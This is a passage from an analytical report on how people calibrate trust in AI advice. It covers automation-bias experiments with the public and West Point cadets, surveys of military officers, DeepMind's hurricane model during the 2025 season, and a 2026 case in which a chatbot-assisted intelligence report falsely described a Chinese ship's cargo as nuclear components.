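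A smaller analysis of whether the changes helped provides better evidence for the theory. Among people who had done badly during practice, those with little background in AI changed answers for the worse about as often as for the better. Among those with the most background, nearly 70% of the changes were corrections. People who know more about AI may therefore be better at choosing when to defer, but Horowitz and Kahn did not assign participants' levels of knowledge, so those who know more may also differ in other ways.

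The difficulty of the task had a larger effect than the description of the algorithm. People changed their answer after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and 1.7 points more often when the message said that the algorithm had been extensively tested. The description also had little effect on people whose general trust in AI was below average. A certificate of testing may therefore persuade mainly the officials who already like AI and do little to reassure sceptics.

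Participants followed the human analyst more often than the algorithm when both had undergone extensive testing and training, but followed the algorithm more often when both were still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect a machine that is still in training to be better than an analyst at the same stage.

### The same test at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the test to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who will become Army officers. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the image. In many harder rounds the image hid a whole feature, so nobody could have verified the answer.

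| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Survey date | May 2025 | 2022 |
| Average share of practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Average AI background score (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which that advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% (95% interval: 4.4% to 12.1%) | 18.2% (95% interval: 15.0% to 21.3%) |

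The percentages in the last row are about twice as high because they leave out the rounds in which the advice was right. They also come from a model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and trust in AI. In a second version of the model, the gap between the groups is 10.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 18. Cadets probably followed wrong advice less often, but the size of the difference is uncertain because they followed it only 20 times.

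Even the last row understates how often wrong advice changed a right answer, because it includes rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the algorithm and so had no reason to change. If first answers were as accurate in the easier rounds as during practice, the public abandoned a right answer about 35% of the time when the algorithm contradicted it, and the cadets about 10%. These figures are rough because time pressure probably made first answers less accurate than during practice.

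The study's result on algorithm aversion is much weaker. Kahn and colleagues report aversion in 45.1% of the public's rounds and 44.4% of the cadets', and conclude that the cadets were just as likely to reject correct advice. But the algorithm was right in only about half of all rounds, or roughly 258 of the cadets' 516, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 cases of aversion among the cadets. If the cadets refused to correct a wrong answer in all 229 cases, they must have first misidentified about 89% of the aircraft in the rounds where the algorithm was right, even though they had identified 77% correctly during practice.

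The count almost certainly includes rounds in which a cadet gave the right answer, the algorithm agreed, and the cadet kept it. It therefore cannot show that the two groups were equally averse, or that aversion was more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the algorithm.

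The cadets also paid more attention to what the message said about testing. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it had not. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. The study's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high as its text does, but the cadets' rate is well below the public's in both. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust.

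That goes too far, because the advice was right about half the time with either description. The cadets responded sensibly to a claim about reliability, but the claim was uninformative. An official is in a similar position when the makers of a new system say they have tested it thoroughly. It is reasonable to give their assurance weight, but the official will still trust the system too much if the tests did not resemble the crisis.

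### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and high-stakes decisions may have protected the cadets, though they do not claim to have proved it. All cadets learn to work with AI tools, and their opinions were more cautious than the public's. Members of the public who agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 points, while among cadets, those who disagreed led by 6.9 points.

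The cadets who took part may not have been typical. The director of a compulsory course emailed 529 cadets and offered them bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total, and 44.6% completed the survey. Because the course was compulsory, the invited group was a fair cross-section of cadets, but conscientious cadets and those interested in AI were perhaps more likely to accept, which would make West Point look better than it is.

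The three-year gap between the surveys is another problem. Kahn and colleagues argue that it matters little because the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. But they also accept that the spread of AI tools since 2022 explains part of the cadets' higher background scores. A new survey of the public would show how much of the difference is due to the gap.

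West Point also selects its students before it trains them. The cadets were more likely than the public group to be studying science or engineering (59% compared with 36%) and to be men (72% compared with 43%). They all attended one American academy, while the public group came from nine countries. If knowledge of AI had protected the cadets, people with more of it should have resisted wrong advice better, but in the model, the background score had no clear relationship with automation bias. The score is crude, so this does not rule out an effect of AI education, but that explanation has no direct support.

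A simpler possibility is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. Each round offered two choices, so guessing would be right half the time. The public group got only 52% right in practice, even though the images were clear and there was no time limit. Some of these participants may not have understood the task or may not have tried very hard.

People who are good at a task have good reason to reject more advice. Let p be the chance that the participant is right and a the chance that the adviser is right. If their errors are independent and they disagree, then:

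P(adviser is right | they disagree) = a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + p(1 − a)]

If an algorithm is right 70% of the time and contradicts a participant who is right 52% of the time, there is a 68% chance that the algorithm is correct, so the participant should change the answer. If the participant is right 77% of the time, the chance is only 41%, and the participant should keep the answer. Two people with the same opinion of the algorithm should therefore respond differently to its advice if their own accuracy differs enough.

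Horowitz and Kahn's larger sample fits this pattern. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. In the West Point comparison, however, the gap remained after adjustment for practice scores. Five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment may not have removed all of the effect of skill.

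Skill, effort and selection are at least as plausible explanations as AI training. To separate their effects, researchers could test the same cadets on arrival and at graduation, or randomly give only some of them the training before the test. Until then, the result indicates that these future officers were less easily misled than the young people in the public group, but not why. It also casts doubt on the earlier assumption that the public can stand in for the military in this task.

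### Professionals who expect AI to replace them

Christopher Whyte, who teaches homeland security and emergency preparedness at Virginia Commonwealth University, studied how national security decision-makers responded to AI in different roles during a simulated crisis. His paper *Artificial Intelligence and the "Great Machine" Problem* (2025) reports that participants became wary of overstepping and less willing to act assertively when AI tools appeared to be shaping important events. They showed no such restraint when there was no AI or when it gave only limited help to human analysts.

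Participants who believed that AI could fully replace their professional work did not become more cautious, and education did less to steer them towards prudent decisions. The VCU Wilder School, where Whyte works, says that almost 700 American and European professionals took part and that most thought AI could improve human abilities. The few who expected AI to replace their profession and human expertise in general accepted risks and pressed ahead rashly. Whyte calls the problem the "Great Machine", an allusion to the discredited "Great Man" theory, which explains history through the actions of exceptional individuals.

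Whyte measured how boldly people acted in a crisis in which AI was, by the university's account, part of the threat. This is different from automation bias, because a person could act rashly without accepting any advice from a machine. His finding matters for trust because officials' general beliefs about AI seem to have affected their behaviour separately from any facts about the system involved. But he could not assign people their beliefs. Those who expect AI to replace their profession might also take more risks in a crisis without AI, or might be less attached to the profession's usual precautions.

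The majority's caution also had a possible drawback. The VCU Wilder School notes that national security organisations train their staff to hesitate less in moments of uncertainty. Hesitation prevents harm in a false alarm but can use up the time needed to respond to a real attack. Whether AI made these professionals more prudent or just slower depends on whether the threat was real, as it does for the officer watching a missile display.

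Whyte concludes that organisations need more sophisticated remedies than raising awareness of AI. This fits Horowitz and Kahn's finding that people with a little background deferred to the algorithm more than complete beginners did. A short course that leaves officials with a single impression of AI, good or bad, could make their judgement worse.

### What officers mean when they say they trust AI

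The evidence from more senior officers concerns what they say about AI rather than what they do with its advice. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reported an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which teach many future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war against an equally powerful adversary and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including accuracy, human control and the number of civilian deaths. This method, a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate each feature's effect separately.

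Average trust was 0.70 for the most accurate technology and 0.59 for the least accurate. Trust averaged 0.68 when people and machines shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. International regulation also raised trust compared with no regulation. Whether American adversaries or allies used the same technology made no clear difference.

The number of civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust. Average trust fell to 0.47 when the number was highest. In the statistical model, going from the lowest number of deaths to the highest reduced trust by 0.31, nearly three times the 0.11 gained by going from the lowest accuracy to the highest.

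Lushenko defined trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. The officers seem to have rated something broader, partly whether the technology would work and partly whether they approved of using it, because a weapon can work as designed and still kill many civilians, and an international rule does not by itself make a sensor more accurate. A commander needs to make both judgments, but a high rating from such a survey does not show that an officer would believe the system's next report.

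One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Taken literally, this is algorithm aversion, because no evidence of reliability could change the officer's mind. But the same officer accepted that AI would be a big part of the military's future, and might well follow its advice in practice. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, had warned that officers can approve technologies they do not trust. If they also relied on those technologies, their reliance would exceed their trust, in Lee and See's terms, and researchers who surveyed only attitudes would miss it.

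The survey was also small. *Trust but Verify*, an earlier Modern War Institute article by Lushenko, reports usable answers from nearly 100 officers. It describes them as a convenience sample, meaning people he could reach easily, who do not represent the US military. The scenario involved wartime technology, such as systems for strikes or intelligence collection, but his 2026 paper applies the results to leaders' decisions about strategy. He argues that officers draw on similar considerations at every level, and suggests that researchers who disagree test scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. Until someone runs those tests, the survey is better evidence about trust in weapons than about trust in advice to a president.

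In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, especially those that contributed most to the mission. This does not necessarily contradict the West Point result, because Kahn and colleagues compared cadets with young civilians and observed their responses to particular pieces of advice. Cadets could trust AI more than senior officers do and still be harder to mislead than young civilians.

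### From a survey task to a crisis

Random assignment is the main strength of the aircraft experiments. Because people received their messages at random, any difference between responses to "tested" and "still in training" must come from the message or from random variation. No historical case can isolate a cause so cleanly. The West Point comparison lacks this advantage for its main finding, because people were not randomly assigned to be cadets.

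The experiments are least informative about advice that people cannot check. Kahn and colleagues had to exclude the harder rounds from their measure of automation bias because even a careful participant could not always have found the right answer. An official who receives a satellite warning is usually in the same position. Horowitz and Kahn found that people deferred more in harder rounds, so the published rates of automation bias may be too low for situations where independent checks are impossible. They could equally be too high for trained operators with other sensors to consult.

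Participants also always made their own judgement before hearing the machine's, which is unusual. The Patriot crew in 2003, for example, began with a missile symbol on the screen. Making a first judgement gives people something to compare the advice with, so it may have made participants less prone to the automation bias being measured. The design also excluded errors of omission, because participants had to classify every aircraft and never had to notice one without an alarm.

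Participants also could not learn over months of use how trustworthy the adviser was. A system that is wrong once in 1,000 reports would give wrong advice to only about one participant in 100 over ten rounds, so the researchers needed errors to be far more frequent to have enough cases to study. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how operators respond when a machine that has given correct reports for years makes its first serious error.

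Participants also worked alone and risked nothing by being wrong. On the Vincennes, the captain's adviser relied on colleagues he knew, and their reports reinforced one another. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a crisis. Kahn and colleagues propose experiments with teams, mid-career officers and non-commissioned officers, the experienced enlisted personnel who operate many of these systems. The aircraft task would test crisis judgement more closely if, after weeks of mostly correct reports, such a team saw the machine's label first and had to agree on an answer before it could check.

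## Hurricane forecasters and a new AI model, 2025

Hurricane forecasters can learn how often an adviser is right, unlike the participants in the aircraft experiments. They issue a new forecast every six hours while a storm lasts, and within days they can see how wrong each one was. In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which forecasts storms in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, used AI models in its live operations for the first time. The most accurate model came from Google DeepMind, and forecasters had to decide how much to rely on it while storms were approaching inhabited coasts.

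### How the model works

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Global models predict a storm's track well because large-scale winds steer the storm. But their grid is too coarse to capture the processes near the storm's centre that change its intensity, which is its maximum sustained wind. Regional models use a finer grid over a smaller area, and they predict intensity better than global models but track less well.

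DeepMind's model has no such equations. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) explain that they trained it on four decades of global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The model takes two snapshots of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the next one. It then uses that prediction as a new snapshot and repeats the process to forecast up to 15 days ahead. At each step it also estimates where any cyclone's centre is and how strong the winds are. The cyclone records were essential for these estimates because the global data average the weather over cells about 28 kilometres wide, which smooths away a hurricane's strongest winds.

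The model normally produces an ensemble of 50 forecasts, using four separately trained networks and random variations within each. Forecasters can use their average as a single prediction and their spread as a measure of uncertainty.

James Franklin, a former branch chief at the NHC, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns in past weather that a person could not find unaided. The model was opaque to forecasters, with about 180 million adjustable numbers in each of its four networks, but Google's engineers worked closely with scientists at the NHC and Colorado State University. In June 2025, DeepMind described the underlying method in a preprint, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025), and began publishing live cyclone forecasts. The peer-reviewed paper on the cyclone model did not appear until August 2026, long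 after the season had ended.

### Errors in the 2025 season

The NHC checks its own forecasts and the models' forecasts after every season. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on identical sets of Atlantic forecasts. Track error is the distance in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each) between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's centre. Intensity error is the difference in knots between the predicted and actual maximum wind.

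| Forecast | Track error: 1 day ahead | 3 days | 5 days | Intensity error: 1 day ahead | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, ensemble average | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| NHC official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| HCCA, a weighted blend of models | 31.3 | 87.4 | 162.4 | 9.2 | 17.7 | 21.3 |
| European physics-based global model | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 35.3 |
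| HAFS-A, US regional hurricane model | 45.1 | 107.1 | 180.2 | 10.7 | 16.2 | 21.8 |
| GFS, US physics-based global model | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 12.8 | 25.8 | 32.2 |
| Simple baseline | 88.8 | 293.5 | 428.8 | 13.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |

The baseline uses only the storm's recent behaviour and historical averages, so its error shows how hard the season was to predict. The NHC defines skill as the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than the baseline's. For three-day track forecasts, skill was 77% for DeepMind, 72% for the official forecast and 56% for GFS.

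The NHC calls DeepMind's advantage over its own track forecasts slight, but the model's errors were 15% to 18% smaller from one to three days ahead. The official forecasts were a strong benchmark, since they had set accuracy records at every lead time in 2024, before the NHC used AI (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025, *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*). In 2025, though, forecasters could consult DeepMind's output before writing the official forecasts, so the two were not independent.

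DeepMind's advantage in the Atlantic disappeared at five days. In DeepMind's own tests on storms worldwide in 2023 and 2024, by contrast, its average five-day error was 230 kilometres, against 370 for the European ensemble. The Atlantic comparison includes only 59 five-day forecasts and uses a different version of the European model, so it does not refute the earlier result. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's five-day track error was 87 nautical miles, against 112 for the official forecast and 136 for the European model, but its five-day intensity error was 16.7 knots, clearly worse than HAFS-A's 12.0. A forecaster who trusted the model equally for every ocean, quantity and lead time would have trusted it too much in some cases.

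There is also less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because successive forecasts for the same storm tend to have similar errors. The comparison includes 170 Atlantic forecasts for one day ahead, but they come from at most 11 of the season's 13 storms, since DeepMind's output was not available for the first two.

John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, who helped write the NHC's report, also co-wrote DeepMind's paper, so an outside check is useful. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested DeepMind's underlying method, FGN, on storms around the world. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than the European physics-based ensemble did. It underestimated peak winds, but they measured those winds on the coarse global grid and did not use the separate cyclone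 predictions that DeepMind had added to correct this weakness.

The model kept its lead in track forecasting into the 2026 season. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), published on 10 September, used Franklin's figures to report that DeepMind had produced the best track forecasts so far in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, again ahead of the NHC's own. The busiest weeks of the 2025 Atlantic season came after 10 September, so the final 2026 ranking could still change.

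### Hurricane Melissa

On the morning of 25 October 2025, Melissa was a tropical storm south-east of Jamaica with winds of 60 knots, moving at about one knot. The forecaster on duty, Philippe Papin, explained his forecast publicly in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025).

The models' forecasts differed for the next day and a half. DeepMind's model and an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) predicted that the storm would move west or slightly south of west, while the main physics-based models predicted that it would move west-north-west, towards Jamaica. Papin discounted GFS, whose track had been too far east compared with the others since the storm formed. He moved the official track slightly south for the first two days, citing the two AI models as the season's best track guidance so far.

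About 40 of DeepMind's 50 ensemble members predicted that Melissa would reach Category 5 (sustained winds of at least 137 knots). Papin wrote that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty", but called it a possibility. He forecast a peak of 135 knots in two days, one step below Category 5, since the Center gives winds in 5-knot steps. His forecast was at the high end of the guidance and closest to DeepMind's average, so he had accepted most of what the model predicted.

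Papin also had physical reasons to expect rapid strengthening. Aircraft and radar data showed that the storm had become better aligned from top to bottom. The winds that had been tilting it seemed to be affecting it less. The sea surface was 30 to 31 °C, and the warm water extended deep below it. These observations made the prediction plausible even though he could not see how the network had produced it.

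Agreement among 40 of the 50 ensemble members was much weaker evidence than agreement among 40 separate models would have been, because all 50 members came from four networks trained on the same data and started from the same estimate of the current weather. Alet and colleagues found that the model's intensity ensembles were slightly too narrow on average, so an outcome forecast by 80% of members did not necessarily have an 80% chance of happening.

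Melissa became a Category 5 hurricane and struck Jamaica on 28 October. Papin's forecast had put its centre inland by 12:00 UTC that day, but a satellite image shows it just offshore at 14:00. Forecasting one category too low probably did little harm, since the same bulletin warned Jamaica of catastrophic flooding and told people to complete all preparations that day. The outcome does not prove that 80% was the right probability, because a Category 5 storm would be only 1.6 times as likely with a true chance of 80% as with a true chance of 50%.

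ECMWF's *Newsletter #186* reports that its AI ensemble missed Melissa's rapid strengthening entirely, while some members of its physics-based ensemble captured it. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) describes ECMWF's AI model as excellent at forecasting track in 2025 but with essentially no skill at forecasting intensity. Papin had cited both ECMWF's and DeepMind's AI models for Melissa's track, but only DeepMind's for its intensity. He showed calibrated trust by judging each model separately on each task.

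DeepMind's model starts from ECMWF's estimates of the atmosphere, so it could inherit their errors. After Melissa rapidly intensified, ECMWF's estimates of its central pressure were wrong by around 60 hectopascals (hPa), even though aircraft had observed the storm well. To reduce the problem, forecasters shift a model's output to match the storm's latest observed position and strength. In the version of this correction that Alet and colleagues used for their tests, the shift shrinks to zero over two days.

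### Why a record could replace an explanation

The forecasters could learn how large the network's errors usually were without understanding how it worked. After each forecast, they could compare the predicted position and wind with the observed ones, and do the same for every other model. By late October they had months of these comparisons. An explanation of the network's internal calculations could not have replaced them, because Papin could not have learned from it how often the model was right.

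The rival models also remained useful after DeepMind had overtaken most of them. Alet and colleagues found that DeepMind's errors were no more correlated with the physics-based models' errors than those were with one another, and often less. Adding DeepMind to the NHC's standard blend of models, using a weighted average, improved the blend's track forecasts by an average of 28% and its intensity forecasts by 6%. The best weights gave DeepMind 75% for latitude and 89% for longitude, but only 42% for wind speed. A forecaster who stopped using the physics-based models would therefore lose valuable information, especially about intensity.

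The record is thinner for rapid intensification, a rise of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. The 2025 Atlantic season had 23 such episodes. Forecasters measure success with the critical success index:

critical success index = correct predictions / (correct predictions + false alarms + missed events)

In DeepMind's tests, its model scored 0.5 on the index, compared with just under 0.3 for leading operational models. A score of 0.5 still means one false alarm or missed event for every correct prediction. Cangialosi told CNN (2025) that AI "has errors, just like every other approach", and that no model could give exactly the right answer on a storm's impacts.

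A model's track record also applies only to the version that was tested. By September 2026 Google was showing forecasts from a newer, experimental system with 64 ensemble members. Forecasters can reasonably expect a successor to perform well, but they still have to check its forecasts against real storms.

### An experiment that withheld the strongest storms

A model with a good record might still fail when a storm is stronger than any in its training data. Past seasons offer few chances to test this, so Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created the situation artificially in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

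The researchers used FourCastNet, an earlier AI weather model, and global weather data from 1979 to 2015. They made one training set by removing every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed nearly all hurricanes of Category 3 and above. It also removed a quarter of the data, so they made a control set of the same size by deleting other moments at random. They trained five copies of the model on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, running each forecast from 51 slightly different starting conditions.

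The models trained on strong storms predicted the intensification fairly well, although they tended to underestimate it. The models trained without strong storms predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa, while the real storms' pressures fell below 970. If a storm was already stronger than anything in their training data when the forecast began, these models predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all of their runs began with a weakening, but the real storm's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day.

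Nothing in the output showed that these forecasts were wrong. The version trained without strong storms also forecast global weather, storm tracks and weaker hurricanes about as well as the others. An agency that judged it by those results would have had no reason to suspect a problem until the first strong storm.

Sun and colleagues also trained models with strong storms removed from only one ocean basin at a time. Models trained without strong Atlantic storms could still predict some of those storms' intensification, apparently because they had learned from Pacific storms, and the reverse was also true. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics did not help in the same way, because different physical processes drive them. The training data seems to need examples that are strong enough and driven by the same processes.

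These results do not mean that DeepMind's model would have failed in the same way on Melissa. Its training data included many Category 5 hurricanes, and its developers gave cyclones extra weight. Alet and colleagues argue that their results challenge the view that machine learning handles extremes poorly, and they do for the kinds of extremes already in the records. But their main tests withheld later years, not the strongest storms, so they don't show how the model would handle a hurricane unlike any in its training data. Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet because retraining is expensive. They expect other models to share the weakness because they learn in a similar way, which is plausible, but nobody can be sure until someone repeats the experiment with a model trained directly on cyclone records.

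### Other civil emergencies

Forecasters of rainfall or river levels can build a similar record, because they can check a new model against gauges every day and run older models beside it. But few of those days will bring a severe flood, and the worst floods may be unlike anything in a city's past. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines one such case, the unprecedented rain that fell on Dubai in 2024. The experiment with separate ocean basins suggests that similar events elsewhere might partly make up for the lack of local examples, but Sun and colleagues caution that each type of extreme weather needs its own test.

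Officials may need a tool for a major industrial accident or an earthquake in a particular city before enough comparable events have occurred to establish its track record. Rescue teams can check a software-generated damage map on the ground, but only after they have used it to choose where to go. Real events are even rarer in missile warning, and an adversary, unlike a hurricane, may try to deceive the sensors.

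Even a well-tested forecast may give an emergency manager only part of the information they need. The warnings for Jamaica covered floods, landslides and storm surge as well as wind, but Alet and colleagues list cyclone rainfall, surge and precise gusts as future work. A model's good record on storm tracks is no reason to trust its estimates of flooding.

Emergency managers must also prepare for unlikely events. If a precaution costs one-thousandth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking when the chance of that loss exceeds 0.1%. An ensemble of 50 forecasts cannot show a chance that small, because each forecast represents 2%. DeepMind's model is fast enough to produce 1,000 forecasts, and Alet and colleagues found that, for such decisions, 1,000 forecasts seven days ahead were more useful than 50 five days ahead. But more forecasts cannot correct an error they all share. In the experiment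 by Sun and colleagues, the version trained without strong storms produced 5,100 forecasts from each of two starting stages, and none reached the lowest pressures of the real storms.

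## The false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship, 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US military officials read an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. They prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials discovered that an analyst had produced the report with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The hurricane forecasters of 2025 knew which model had produced each prediction and how well it had done that season, but the military officials had no such information when they read the report.

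The episode became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

### From a cargo list to a military operation

The analyst, who worked in special operations, asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The intelligence came from the Hawaii-based US Special Operations Command Pacific. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined publicly available information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) from government files and answered that the ship held nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent the report out.

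The military quickly began planning to intercept the ship. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two of CNN's four sources described preparations for an armed boarding, and the other two said military aircraft were in the air. Officials called off the operation shortly before it was due to begin, after looking at the report more closely and finding the error. One source called the report "entirely false", and CNN also quoted the remark that it "almost started a war".

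Newspapers that retold the story disagree about who found the error. The Jerusalem Post credits a special operations analyst, and The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits "more experienced analysts". Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian article that follows CNN closely, says only that officials re-examined an analyst's report. The Jerusalem Post may have confused the analyst who wrote the report with the people who checked it, and The Indian Express gives no source for its version.

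### How strong the evidence is

The entire account comes from four people whom CNN did not name. Dozens of newspapers repeated it, which does not make it more certain because they all relied on CNN, much as two displays fed through one component can show the same false attack. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, which neither confirms nor refutes the story. The sources may also have had their own motives. They spoke during a heated public argument about AI, and CNN published the story days before Chinese leader Xi Jinping was due in Washington.

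Still, the sources described a specific sequence of events that the Pentagon could easily have denied. Their central claim, that a false AI-assisted report set off preparations for a boarding, is credible but unconfirmed. Several details that would help explain the error are missing.

| Open question | What the accounts contain | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot did the analyst use? | Either a commercial product or a government one | Other analysts may still rely on it |
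| What was the cargo? | Only that the chatbot misidentified it | Mistaking an ordinary machine part for a nuclear one is a different fault from inventing a cargo |
| What made officials look again? | Only that they did so shortly before the operation | A compulsory review will happen next time, but a lucky hunch may not |
| Did the analyst check the answer? | Only that the analyst used AI for both the analysis and the write-up | The remedy could be better training, a better tool or a second reader |
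| Who ordered the preparations? | Only "the US military" | It would show how many senior people accepted the claim |

The system's access to secret intercepts suggests that it ran on a classified network, although the analyst could have supplied the material by hand, as The Indian Express reported. A former senior official told CNN that the government's own tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, the analyst would have learned little about how reliable the answers were from knowing that the tool was the government's.

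TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that there is no information about which checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation.

### What Congress asked for

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, responded within two days by writing to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. They asked for immediate investigations by inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government departments. The senators wanted the watchdogs to have unrestricted access to records of any similar undisclosed incidents, according to *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), an article by the Azerbaijani news agency Report.

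The letter does not independently confirm CNN's story. All three senators hold leading positions on committees that oversee intelligence or defence, so they might have had their own information. But the passages of the letter quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* refer to "a public report" and a "potential AI-hallucination" (a plausible but false statement from an AI system).

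Two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, later cited the ship in a letter to President Trump that was mainly about his own use of chatbots. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, they requested a closed-door briefing by 11 November. By early October, the press had reported no official explanation of the affair, inspector general's findings or new rule on checking AI-assisted intelligence.

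### How the grounds for doubt disappeared

A manifest describes goods in commercial terms, and many industrial goods have both civilian and nuclear uses. Working out the intended use may take an engineer, as it did with Iraq's aluminium tubes. It is unknown whether this manifest listed anything so ambiguous.

A large language model working with such material can invent a fact, misread a real item on the list, or join two true but unrelated facts, such as an intercepted message about one shipment and the manifest of another. Any of these mistakes could produce the same fluent sentence, and a reader who saw only that sentence could not tell which mistake had occurred, or whether any had.

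Combining the sources could also have made the finding look stronger than it was. Public records and secret intercepts are different kinds of evidence, so an analyst would normally be somewhat more confident when they agree. But here one chatbot interpreted both. If it had already linked the ship to a nuclear programme because of an ambiguous intercept, it could have treated an ordinary item on the manifest as more evidence of that link. Two analysts who each read one source without seeing the other's conclusion would have tested the finding much better.

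At this stage the analyst still had reasons for caution. The chatbot's answer was on the screen below the question, so the analyst could see how leading the question was, whether the answer contained any hedges, and whether it cited a particular line of the manifest. The analyst could also have asked again in different words to see if the answer changed.

The second use of AI probably removed most of these clues. Nobody has published the report, so its exact wording is unknown, but a standard intelligence report does not normally include the author's conversation with a chatbot. Reformatting added no evidence about the cargo, but it made the report more credible because, according to Știrile ProTV, military officials trust this kind of document. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* says they treated it as regular intelligence.

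Officials had a sensible reason to trust the format. Until recently, an analyst had to read the sources, compare them and write out the argument to produce such a report, and that work tends to expose gaps in the evidence. A finished report was therefore indirect evidence that somebody had done the work. A chatbot can produce the same headings and measured tone in seconds from a finding nobody has examined, so the format no longer shows how much work went into the report.

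Suppose, for illustration, that reports in this format are right 95% of the time when an analyst has read the sources, and 70% of the time when a chatbot has done the analysis and nobody has checked it. If one report in ten is unchecked, overall accuracy falls only to 92.5%, a decline few readers would notice. But the unchecked reports would account for 40% of all the wrong ones, and an official who received an unchecked report would think it 95% reliable when the true figure was 70%.

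The people making the decision in 2026 could not tell that the claim about the Chinese ship came from a computer, because it looked like an analyst's judgement. Decision-makers on USS Vincennes had a similar problem with the "F-14" label, which was a human guess that looked like computer output.

Automation bias is therefore a poor description of the officials' mistake. The analyst may well have relied on the chatbot too much, but the officials did not know they were relying on one, so even an official who distrusted AI completely would have had no reason to object. They trusted special operations intelligence, which had presumably earned their trust with earlier reports that people wrote.

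The report's subject must have made it easier to believe. The United States was at war with Iran and had vowed to keep it from acquiring nuclear weapons, so many officials would have considered a secret delivery plausible. That suspicion was a reasonable starting point, but it may have influenced both the analyst's question and how officials read the answer, in which case it was counted twice.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

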